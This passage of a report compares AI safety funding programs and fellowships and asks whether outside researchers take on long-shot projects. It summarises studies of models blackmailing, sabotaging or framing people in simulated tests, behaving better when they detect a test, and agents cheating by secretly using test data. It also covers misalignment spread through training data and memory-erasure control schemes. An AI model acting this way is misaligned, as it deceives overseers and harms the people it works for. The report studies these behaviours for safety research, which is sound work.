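2. UK AISI checked who was eligible. Its "Research Sponsors", experts who would later advise the applicants, then judged each idea on five criteria and shortlisted 101.
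3. Each shortlisted team spent three or four weeks with a sponsor, improving its methods, plans and budget.
4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions.

The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winners came from eight countries.

The table gives the five criteria.

| Criterion | What applicants had to show |
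|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem within the fund's scope |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes, realistic for the time and budget |
| Innovation | An original approach that goes beyond incremental improvement |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route to practical use, with some thought for what industry or regulators need |
| Team | Relevant expertise, a track record and a reasonable budget |

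The innovation criterion favors long shots, and company fellowships have no obvious equivalent. But a proposal had to pass all five criteria, which makes it harder to fund one that is brilliant in one respect but weak in another. Suppose reviewers score each criterion out of ten and require at least six. A proposal with sevens throughout would pass, while a theorist's proposal with ten for innovation, nine each for relevance, feasibility and team, and five for actionability would fail despite averaging 8.4.

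How much this mattered depends on how strictly reviewers applied the criteria. UK AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiments, or between immediate and long-term effects, and it accepts a research paper as an output. A mathematician could therefore promise a paper on whether some guarantee is possible without promising that it is.

About 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications failed at the first stage, before the independent panel saw them. UK AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. If it kept to that schedule, it reviewed about 160 applications per working day, slightly more than OpenAI had to handle for the Fast Grants. The institute's alignment team and chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, reviewed every application. Irving previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He and his colleagues do not answer to a company, but they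 belong to the same research community as the companies' safety staff and may share some of its assumptions.

Contributors could also have more influence than "outside selection" suggests, because each funder was allowed to review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI joined too late to do so. Anthropic and AWS were partners from the beginning, but it is unclear whether either scored any applications.

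### Where the £27 million went

The British government said in a February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that over £27 million was "now available" and that a second round would open in the summer, which could mean that some of the money was for the second round. But the project now says on its website that UK AISI awarded over £27 million in the first round alone.

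The website is probably right, since the extra money seems to have been raised for the first round and spent on it. OpenAI said its grant would increase the number of projects that could be funded "in the current round". In November 2025, after the planned date for decisions, Irving (2025) wrote on social media that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. The partners then added £12 million, and the awards followed about three months late.

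The figures do not quite match. Irving's numbers imply that about 100 projects would have cost £28 million to £32 million, or around £300,000 each, while the £27 million awarded to 60 projects averages £450,000 each. The board may have preferred more expensive projects, or the total may include computing credits. Some of the awarded money may also not have been paid yet, since UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears.

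The second round has not happened. UK AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### What the companies' own teams study

Judging whether the 60 projects are off-roadmap requires knowing what companies already work on. Strauss and colleagues compared company and university research, drawing on about 9,400 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Their comparison is a starting point, but its categories are too broad to classify individual projects. For example, a new economic theory of AI behavior and a small improvement to a chatbot's training could both count as alignment.

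Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) used narrower categories in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They reviewed the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, and considered the companies' incentives to pursue each approach. They identified three approaches with few or no company papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: multi-agent safety, model organisms, and safety by design, which means building systems whose structure makes them safe.

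Two of these gaps have since narrowed. Anthropic's fellows now study model organisms with mentors from the company, and Google DeepMind has taken up multi-agent safety. A company can therefore add a topic to its own roadmap while an outside project funded to study it is still under way.

OpenAI is especially hard to classify. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, it had no public alignment agenda and no named successor to the Superalignment team. It did have teams for interpretability, robustness, oversight and the safety of pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. Applicants to the Alignment Project in 2025 could not have looked up whether OpenAI was already working on their questions.

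### Eleven of the projects

UK AISI chose three projects to illustrate the range. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four more in Canada, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* (Stanford MS&E) covers two at Stanford, and *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (TSE, 2026) names one led by economists in Toulouse and at Northwestern. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany announced a grant that appears to belong to the same round. The table's last column is an estimate based on what companies have made public.

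| Researchers | Field | Question | Off-roadmap for the companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Machine learning | Can an AI system be useful with little agency of its own? | Probably |
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Economics | Which rules and memory limits make AI systems behave well? | Probably |
| Smolin and Dworczak | Economics | How should people interact with AI systems that may be misaligned? | Probably |
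| Kahn | Physics | Can simulated physics data test theories of how AI learns? | Probably |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | Physics | Can developers predict and steer the outcome of training? | Unclear |
| Van Roy | Mathematics | How can training produce a catastrophically misaligned system? | Unclear |
| Jin | Game theory | What can be guaranteed when several AI agents work together? | Unclear |
| Duchi, Johari and Van Roy | Statistics | What data would reflect people's honest preferences? | Probably not |
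| Kong | Statistics | Can developers rely on corrective training after release? | Probably not |
| Jiang | Statistics | How can testers estimate failures too rare to observe? | Probably not |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Machine learning | Can models tell when someone is testing them? | Probably not |

Nine of the 11 projects rely on economics, game theory, statistics, mathematics or physics. The 11 are not a random sample, since UK AISI picked three for variety and some universities publicize their grants more than others. But even if the other 49 projects were all ordinary machine learning, these nine would make up 15 percent of the 60 awards. The true share is probably higher, because UK AISI says the 60 also include cognitive science and learning theory.

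A project from an unusual discipline can address a question that companies care about. Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, wants to estimate how often a model fails when failures are too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions once in ten million conversations. A test of 100,000 conversations would have a 1 percent chance of catching this, but a company with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. Any large developer therefore has a strong reason to study the problem itself and has probably already considered it, though Jiang's statistical tools may be new to it.

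Yonatan Kahn's project is further from the companies' immediate needs. Researchers who train a model on text from the internet don't know exactly what process produced the text, so they can't easily check whether the model has learned that process. Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, plans to use simulated data from high-energy physics, where the underlying quantities are known. This could settle basic questions about how models learn, but the results might not apply to models trained on language.

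### Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build an AI system called Scientist AI that is safe by design.

One part of the system tracks where web text comes from and how trustworthy it is. An ordinary model learns to continue whatever people have written, including their lies and flattery. LawZero hopes that tracking sources will help a model separate fact from opinion and make it less likely to copy bad behavior.

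In another part, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a checker with no aims should have no reason to deceive anybody.

LawZero's approach depends on a system becoming very good at judging what is true without acquiring goals. It could fail if the written exchange leaves out what the components actually relied on, or if a much more capable proposer misleads the checker. Developers might also reject the design because their customers want agents that carry out tasks, although they could still use a Scientist AI to check what an agent plans to do.

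The project is a long shot and the clearest example of the three of work that companies leave to others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft compete to sell AI agents, while LawZero wants to show that a very different kind of system would be safer. Parts of the method are less unusual. In 2024, for example, OpenAI researchers published work on training one model to write solutions that another can check.

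Bengio is also one of the fund's seven advisers. UK AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, but it is unclear how it did so for an adviser's own organization. The award is therefore weaker evidence that an unknown researcher with an equally radical idea could also have won.

### Mechanism design

Mechanism design is a branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that will lead self-interested people to produce it. In one type of auction, for instance, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders gain nothing by understating what the item is worth to them. Information design, a related field, studies how people's behavior depends on what they know.

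Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues want to apply both fields to AI. They will model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. They will also study "memory design", which makes use of a developer's ability to make an AI system forget.

A developer could give an agent the same chance to steal money 100 times, erasing its memory after each one, and make only one of them real. The agent could not tell which one was real, so if it was trying to avoid getting caught, it would have a reason to behave honestly every time. Nobody could do this with a human employee, who would remember the earlier tests.

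The economists are relying on AI systems to respond to incentives consistently enough for such theories to apply. A language model may instead behave differently because of a small change in wording, or notice a detail that reveals which case is real.

Whether the project is a long shot depends on what counts as success. Economists of this standing will almost certainly produce good theoretical papers. A developer is much less likely to one day control a highly capable system with rules derived from those papers, but this would matter a great deal if it happened. The project is probably outside the research plans of the companies in the fund. Google DeepMind works on related problems, but Google does not contribute to the Alignment Project.

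### Predictable optimizers

An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimizers produce capable models, but developers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions an optimizer will reach. For example, a model that has learned to help users and one that has learned to please whoever is grading it could score equally well in training, and the developer could not tell from the score alone which one they had.

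Eva Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimizer called Energy Conserving Descent. Ordinary training resembles a ball that loses energy as it rolls downhill and settles in whichever valley it reaches. In the new method, the ball keeps its energy and keeps moving. If the ball's motion follows the distribution that the theory predicts, developers could calculate how likely each kind of solution is and make the good kind more likely.

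Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, will test the method at a larger scale. They will also test whether a change to the attention blocks of transformers, the parts of a language model that relate each word to the others, speeds up training. Finally, they will examine whether they can steer training toward complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

The project will improve safety only if the method works on large models, the predicted distribution still holds there, researchers find a way to favor aligned solutions, and companies adopt the result. If the chances of these were, to use invented numbers, 50, 50, 20 and 50 percent, the overall chance would be 2.5 percent. A project can therefore be a long shot even when each of its steps is plausible.

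The second test is harder to apply. Every company that trains large models wants better optimizers, because faster training saves money. A company might therefore work on a similar method for commercial reasons and never study whether it makes models safer. The safety question is more likely than the optimizer to fall outside the company's research plans.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund shows that outside management does not guarantee unusual projects. The independent Meridian Institute was running the fund in late 2024, when it called for proposals for its second group of grants. The topics were biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content such as fake images. The fund chose 11 projects from over 100 proposals, and the grants averaged at least $450,000.

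Judging by the titles the Frontier Model Forum published, seven of the 11 projects mainly measure what AI systems can do or how they fail. Morgan State University, for instance, is comparing how well people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI. The University of Illinois is evaluating the cyber risks of agents that can operate a computer. Three others develop tools, including a monitor from Apollo Research for agents that scheme against their users.

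Companies run many tests of this kind before releasing a model, so most of the projects fit their existing roadmaps. The projects are also not long shots, because a competent team will almost certainly produce a benchmark or a set of results. Two projects on groups of AI agents come closer to being long shots outside those roadmaps. The Institute for Decentralized AI is working on oversight of agent networks, and researchers at the University of Toronto are studying how sanctions regulate groups of language models.

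The fund aimed to support independent, standardized evaluations, not to insure against failed methods. Independence matters even when the question is familiar. If a company says its model cannot help a terrorist make a weapon, buyers and governments have good reason to want somebody else to check.

The fund is moving further from long shots. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, now runs it and plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

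### The multi-agent call

Google DeepMind helped write the $10 million call for proposals of June 2026, on a subject that few companies had studied. The subject is therefore on Google DeepMind's research roadmap, though individual proposals may fall outside it. The call may also cover questions that the other large developers ignore.

Some of these questions suit outsiders because no company can answer them alone. Suppose agents from five developers trade with one another and together crash a market. Each company has records only for its own agent and would hesitate to share them with competitors. A university could build a simulation with all five agents, or negotiate access to the records as a neutral party.

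Because Google DeepMind helps define the problem, it may still leave out versions that would be awkward for the company. For example, it could encourage research on how to make millions of interacting agents safer but not on whether developers should release so many so soon. The call's preference for problems with little commercial appeal offers some protection.

Other funders evidently shared Google DeepMind's view that research on groups of agents is important. The AI Safety Fund had already supported two projects on the topic, and Zhijing Jin's award from the Alignment Project is for work on provable guarantees for such groups.

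### Whether outside selection leads to more unusual topics

The four programs differ in who set the topics as well as in who chose the projects.

| Program | Who set the topics | Who chose the projects | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI | OpenAI | Mostly OpenAI's own research problems |
| AI Safety Fund, second group | The fund, which companies and foundations paid for | The fund, under outside management for at least part of the process | Tests of near-term risks |
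| Alignment Project | UK AISI | UK AISI, with an independent panel at the end | A wide range, with much theory |
| Multi-agent call | Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others | The funders | Interactions between AI agents |

Of the four programs, the Alignment Project has the most unusual topics and gave companies the least say. But the AI Safety Fund also had an outside manager, and it mostly paid for tests that companies already knew how to run, so the list of topics seems to matter more than who reads the applications. Reviewers can only choose among the proposals they receive, and a call for biosecurity benchmarks will attract few complexity theorists.

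Four programs are too few to prove this, especially since they differ in other ways. UK AISI set out to find neglected subjects, and a company could do the same. It could publish a list of questions its own staff have decided not to pursue and ask a university to choose the winners. A government could also set up an independent fund and use it only for routine testing.

OpenAI knew roughly what it was paying for when it joined the Alignment Project. Its £5.6 million could fund about 12 projects at the average award. This is good evidence that OpenAI will pay for unusual research when somebody else has found it, which the Fast Grants did not show.

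A company that wanted more research outside its own roadmap could start with the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out on funding. The board may have turned some of them down on their merits, but Irving considered nearly the whole shortlist very promising. At £300,000 to £450,000 each, all 41 would cost between £12 million and £18 million. No second round is planned for 2026.

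## What outside researchers produced, compared with in-house work

If companies leave long shots to outside researchers, those researchers should be working on questions far from the companies' agendas, and their successes should be more surprising than those of company staff. If a company relies on these results, its employees should also be using them.

Most of the published work that can be compared with in-house research comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program. OpenAI's Fast Grants are older, but without a full list of recipients, finding the resulting papers requires searching acknowledgments one paper at a time. Even when a paper's acknowledgments mention OpenAI, its grant may have contributed little to the work, because a professor such as Yu Meng at the University of Virginia normally has several sources of funding.

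The Oxford grant is easier to track because it supports one student, Constantin Venhoff, who planned to base his doctorate on the work, according to the University of Oxford. An Oxford doctorate usually takes three or four years, so his thesis will be a fairer test of the grant than his first papers. The Alignment Project's researchers have had even less time, since UK AISI announced their awards in February 2026.

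The best available comparison is between Anthropic's fellows and its employees. The two groups have worked in the same years and on similar subjects, and differences between companies cannot explain differences in their results.

### How far the questions were from Anthropic's agenda

In circuit tracing, Anthropic's employees invented the method and its fellows extended it. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025 to show how a language model arrives at its next word. It has three main steps:

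1. Researchers train a simpler network to imitate parts of the model. The units of this network, called features, are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. One feature might respond mainly to plural nouns, for example.
2. For a given prompt, software calculates how strongly each active feature affects later features and the next word.
3. The software removes the weak connections, and a person labels the features that remain.

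Researchers can check the resulting diagram by changing a feature and seeing whether the model's answer changes as expected. These diagrams are incomplete, partly because they do not show how the model selects which earlier words to attend to.

Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote free software for the method. No public version existed when they began. Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who were also coauthors of the paper, mentored them, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that their software handles models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while earlier open software for such diagrams stopped at 2 billion. It also works from a single prompt, whereas the earlier software needed a whole dataset.

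These improvements help users, but the question and the method came from Anthropic. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, also released a version at about the same time, so other researchers would have had some tool even without the fellowship.

Model spec midtraining was just as close to the company's agenda. A model spec describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Two fellows, Chloe Li and Nevan Wichers, trained models on documents discussing a spec before showing them examples of good behavior. Their coauthors Sara Price, Samuel Marks and Jon Kutasov were Anthropic employees. The team published its results on May 5 in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). Three days later, the same three employees and eight coauthors published a related study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They had trained Claude on documents about its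 constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have.

Several fellows have also worked on automating safety research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an AI agent that corrects safety failures in other models. Jifan Zhang was a fellow, Henry Sleight worked at Constellation and Joe Benton at Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger system with a similar aim. This overlap fits Anthropic's preference for a few big projects, but it gives little protection if one project fails, because the other could fail for the same reason.

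*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, falls between these two projects. The team used AI agents to study weak-to-strong generalization, the topic OpenAI had listed first in its call for Fast Grants, and did part of the research in the Fellows Program. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, two of the paper's authors, had worked on OpenAI's original paper before they left for a competitor, where they continued this line of research and fellows could take part.

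Even the jailbreak defense that Anthropic credits to a fellow seems to have come from work already under way. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog lists a paper on what looks like the same method in November 2024, a month before the company announced the fellowship. The fellow may have continued that work, or Anthropic may be counting an earlier collaborator as a fellow.

Subliminal learning is the best candidate for a question that wasn't on Anthropic's roadmap. In January 2025 the company published a study of whether training a model on documents about cheating makes it cheat. That July, the fellows wrote about the stranger question of whether a model could pick up a trait from data that had nothing to do with the trait. Both studies are about how training data shapes behavior, so in that broad sense the fellows' project was on the roadmap. Their specific question was probably new to the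 company, though an Anthropic mentor may have suggested it.

### Which results were surprising

In the subliminal learning experiments, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too, although the numbers contained no references to them. Anthropic says that misalignment can spread in the same way, that careful filtering does not stop it, and that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student start from the same base model.

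This matters because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. They can remove text that looks harmful, but no reader would notice a preference for owls in a list of three-digit numbers.

Nief, Fu and colleagues at the University of Chicago later found that the effect was less robust than it had seemed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they repeated the experiment with open models, using 10,000 number sequences for each dataset. LoRA trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original unchanged, which takes less compute than training the whole model. The effect appeared when the addition was moderate in size, weakened when it was very small or very large, and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

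The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a model mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers about favorite animals before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50 percent of answers with the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 13 percent with no instruction.

A company that trains its main models in full may therefore face less risk than the first study suggested. But Nief and colleagues mostly tested harmless preferences in small models, so their results do not rule out misalignment spreading this way in large ones. They also found the effect for several animals where the original study had not. The fellows' discovery was real and very surprising, but its practical importance is still uncertain.

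Anthropic's employees have produced surprises of their own. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find out which of a model's internal states it could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect the words it produces later. For each layer of the model, they calculated

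J = average of (change in the final layer's state ÷ change in this layer's state)

over 1,000 prompts and many positions in the text. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt. Researchers can then multiply any internal state by J and convert the result into a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say.

For example, the team asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens list, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered six instead of eight. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that these patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the team removed them, Claude still wrote fluently but could hardly do any multi-step reasoning.

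Gurnee and colleagues compared the patterns to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think the brain uses for conscious thought, but took no position on whether Claude has experiences. They had searched only for states the model could put into words, and called it surprising that the same states also served as a workspace for reasoning.

A company that kept its staff on safe, short-term questions would be unlikely to produce a paper like this. The paper makes the first view harder to defend, at least for Anthropic, because the most ambitious of these projects came from inside the company. The outside researchers Dehaene and Naccache contributed as expert critics, while Anthropic kept control of the experiments. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions, which they discussed with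 Lindsey over several rounds.

Li and colleagues found a smaller surprise when they used model spec midtraining to give two copies of a model different explanations for the same taste in cheese. One copy read documents that attributed the taste to a belief in affordable goods, and the other read documents that attributed it to a fondness for American culture. Both copies then trained on identical statements about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in subjects such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Since the statements were identical, the difference must have come from the explanations the copies had read.

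### Whether anyone used the results

The agentic misalignment study, which Anthropic credits to fellows, is the clearest case of a company using its fellows' work. AI models handling a simulated company's email sometimes resorted to blackmail. Anthropic says the study covered 16 models from several companies. Anthropic's own models were among those that misbehaved.

Anthropic might have found the problem without the fellows. Its employees were testing Claude 4 during training at the time and saw agentic misalignment there too. They had also published several studies of deception and sabotage by AI models. But the fellows' scenarios gave the company a reusable test, which Kutasov and colleagues used to find out what was wrong with Claude's training. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools for actions such as sending email.

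The employees then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved afterward, averaged over three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens in which an assistant resists similar temptations | 15% |
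| About as much text, in which the assistant also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on situations that resembled the test, and it led to better behavior in a broader assessment of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitations of the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. Anthropic has since used methods from this research to change Claude's safety training.

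Anthropic's interpretability team later used the J-lens to re-examine the blackmail scenario. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading the emails, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its internal states, which suggests that it identified the scenario as a test. When the team suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail after all, so part of its good behavior may have depended on identifying the situation as unreal. A test by fellows had exposed a problem, and employees used that test to change the training and later to question whether the change had worked.

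A company that cared only about its reputation would have had little reason to do this. But it would also be likely if fellows extend the company's own research, because the employees already had the skills, the models and a reason to follow up.

Other companies can also use the results, but do not always agree with them. Li and colleagues tested their midtraining method on the same kind of scenario and cut misbehavior from 68 to 5 percent in one open model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. The leading alternative method reduced it to 48 and 14 percent, respectively, but caught up on the second model with enough training data.

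OpenAI then had less success with a related idea, training on documents about aligned and misaligned AI. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects tended to disappear after further training in reasoning and did not carry over to more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues had found that the benefits of their documents survived later training. OpenAI used documents from another study, so its result does not refute either Anthropic paper, but the method may not work on every model.

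One finding from the midtraining project may well be right but deserves an independent check, because it favors Anthropic, which funded the work and employed the fellows' three coauthors. Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on explaining values, while OpenAI's model spec relies more on explicit rules. The fellows found that adding explanations and adding detailed rules both improved behavior, but explanations were better at stopping a model from twisting its safety rules to justify harm. On one model, explanations reduced the rate of this from 20 to 2 percent, while detailed rules reduced it to 12 percent.

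People outside Anthropic soon started using the circuit-tracing software. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of AI models, built it into a tool that requires no coding. The fellowship also gave Anthropic an experienced collaborator. Piotrowski went on to write the first version of the J-lens with Wes Gurnee and later prepared its code for public release.

The next table rates five of the projects. The ratings are judgments based on what Anthropic had published before each project.

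| Project | Who led it | Distance from Anthropic's agenda | Surprise | Best-documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit-tracing software | Fellows | None | Low | Public research tools |
| Agentic misalignment | Fellows | Small | Moderate | Changes to Claude's safety training |
| Subliminal learning | Fellows | Moderate | High | Further studies by other researchers |
| Model spec midtraining | Fellows | Small | Moderate | Too early to tell |
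| Global workspace and J-lens | Employees | None | High | Tests for hidden reasoning in Claude |

None of the fellows' projects is clearly an outsourced long shot. Subliminal learning comes closest, but it was a quick experiment with a surprising result rather than an attempt at a problem others had failed to solve. The company made the most visible use of a project close to its agenda. This is unsurprising, because a company can act immediately on a fault in its own product but has to understand a strange discovery about number sequences before it can use it.

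### AI agents and 28 human researchers

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues seems at first to compare different kinds of researchers directly. Chen Yueh-Han worked on it as a fellow, with Jiaxin Wen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Kirchner of Anthropic. They had AI agents look for ways to train small models out of ten common faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks.

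Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then saw its scores and tried again. The agents could also read one another's results.

The researchers paid 28 people who had worked in AI safety for at least a year to propose methods for the same tests. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

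However, the humans could not test an idea and improve it. Chen and colleagues write that for this reason "we do not treat this as a direct comparison". The scoring made the restriction more costly. For each test, the researchers calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

and combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. Suppose a method closes half of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third. An ordinary average would be 33 percent, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent would see the zero and fix the weak spot, while a human researcher never got the chance. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

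The agents also had more attempts. Their result for each fault was the best of roughly 150 methods, while the humans had about four ideas per fault. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a typical error of three points, the best would look about eight points better than it really was. Tests on fresh data reduce this problem, and the agents' methods did well on a test the agents had not seen. But their measured lead over the humans is probably larger than their real lead.

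Cost is a stronger argument for the agents. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost around $130. A person who used all eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour earned $1,200.

The 28 people were competing with software, so these results don't compare insiders with outsiders. The agents succeeded on faults that researchers already know how to measure. If agents keep improving, a company will have less reason to pay a fellow to raise a score on a known test, and more reason to pay for work on questions that have no test yet. Chen and colleagues chose well-understood faults partly because an agent's mistakes are harder to notice on problems where people must judge the answer themselves, as they must with many long shots.

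The agents needed watching even on measurable problems. The researchers found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, including attempts to secretly use test data, and excluded those runs. Anthropic also says nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

The researchers also had unusual access. Most fellows work with models that anyone can download, but these researchers used an agent to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model came close to the released model on the ten faults.

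### What published papers leave out

These projects are not a fair sample, because Anthropic chose which fellows' work to advertise and naturally chose work that had gone well. If about 65 percent of more than 200 fellows have published something, at least 130 have results to compare and perhaps 70 do not. The unpublished projects could include failed long shots, ordinary projects that ran out of time, and unfinished work. Anthropic publishes no equivalent figure for its employees, so their failures are even harder to see.

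Companies seldom publish disappointing results, which can make their employees look more original than they are. Suppose a company team tries 20 ideas in a year and writes papers about the best four, while 20 fellows try one idea each and most of them publish whatever they have after four months. Even if the two sets of ideas were equally good, a reader would find the employees' papers more impressive. OpenAI's article on its disappointing midtraining results is useful partly because such articles are rare.

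Credit is also hard to assign. Lindsey and Ameisen mentored the fellows who wrote the circuit-tracing software and co-wrote the global workspace paper. Piotrowski worked on both the software and the paper. Marks and Kutasov advised the midtraining fellows while working on similar training for Claude. A list of authors does not show who had the idea, and a fellow's best idea may appear first in an employee's paper, or the other way around. The two groups also partly overlap, because some people have been fellows and employees in different years.

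Early use is also a biased measure. A finding that helps with the next model can prove useful within months, while a theorem about models that do not exist yet may look useless for ten years. By this measure, the fellows would have been well ahead of the Alignment Project in late 2026, just because they had started earlier and chosen shorter projects.

### A fairer test

A fair comparison would have to begin before anyone knew the results. It could work as follows.

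1. At the start of each project, the researchers write one page on their question, what would count as success and how likely they think it is. Employees, fellows and grantees all do this, and an independent body stores the pages.
2. The company gives the same body a confidential list of the questions its own teams are studying or plan to study.
3. Outside experts read the pages without knowing who wrote them and forecast the results.
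4. After one, three and five years, every project submits a short report in a standard format. Projects that failed or stopped early do so as well.
5. A different group of experts judges the reports without seeing the researchers' names, employers or funders.

Outsiders can now only estimate which questions were off the company's roadmap. The independent body could find out by comparing each project with the confidential list, then publish only a rating.

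The forecasts would make surprise measurable. If experts gave a result a probability of p, its surprise score could be log₂(1/p). A result they considered 90 percent likely would score about 0.15, and one they considered 5 percent likely would score about 4.3. Without forecasts, people tend to decide afterward that they had expected the result. The judges would have to score importance separately, because a surprising result is not necessarily important.

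The judges could measure use by looking for people outside the original team who had relied on the result. They would give little weight to a citation and more to a change in a model's training, or to a safeguard or proof that depended on the result. Much of this use happens in private, so the company would have to show the judges some evidence of it.

Chen and colleagues required their AI agents to write a short paper before each training run, describing the method and the reasons for it. The system then froze the text so the agent could not revise its explanation after seeing the score. Another AI system checked that the code matched the description. None of the main funding programs is known to require anything this strict of human researchers.

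Researchers would need more freedom than the agents had, since good projects often change direction. They could register a new question at any time, as long as the old one stayed on record. The judges would then see that the original idea had failed but had led to something useful.

Hiding the authors' identities would only partly work. A report on the internals of an unreleased Claude model, for example, obviously comes from Anthropic or somebody close to it. The organizers could replace model names and ask the judges to guess where each project came from. If the judges guessed correctly 90 percent of the time, readers would know not to trust the blinding. The organizers should also record each project's budget, length and access to models, so nobody compares a four-month fellowship with two years of work by a large team.

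A harder problem is that long shots rarely succeed. Suppose 60 outside projects and 60 in-house projects each have a 3 percent chance of a breakthrough. Even though the two groups are equally good, the outsiders will finish at least two breakthroughs ahead about one time in five by luck. A single program is therefore too small to settle the question by counting breakthroughs. Several companies and funds would have to use the same forms and combine their results, and the judges would have to give credit for partial progress.

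A joint fund could also test whether its money makes a difference. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. In a similar round, the organizers could fund the 40 strongest proposals and draw lots among the next 40 for the other 20 awards. Five years later, they could compare the 20 proposals that won the draw with the 20 that lost. If the losers had found money elsewhere and done just as well, the awards would have changed little.

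Even if companies refuse to share a list of their research plans in confidence, they could still adopt the one-page registration and the final report, which would take each researcher perhaps a day. Anthropic could start with its next group of fellows and have a full set of outcomes, including the failures, within a year. Grants to theorists would probably not produce a useful comparison until after 2030.

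## Whether the money, time and access are enough for a long shot

The same award can be generous for one long shot and useless for another, depending on what the work requires. Two theorists who spend two years looking for a proof need salaries and little else. An engineer who wants to test a new way of training large models may need more computing power than any grant in this field would buy.

### What the awards cost and what they buy

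The average Fast Grant was $200,000, if OpenAI paid out the full $10 million. The average Alignment Project award was £450,000, or about $600,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. The Alignment Project can sometimes give a single project more than £1 million.

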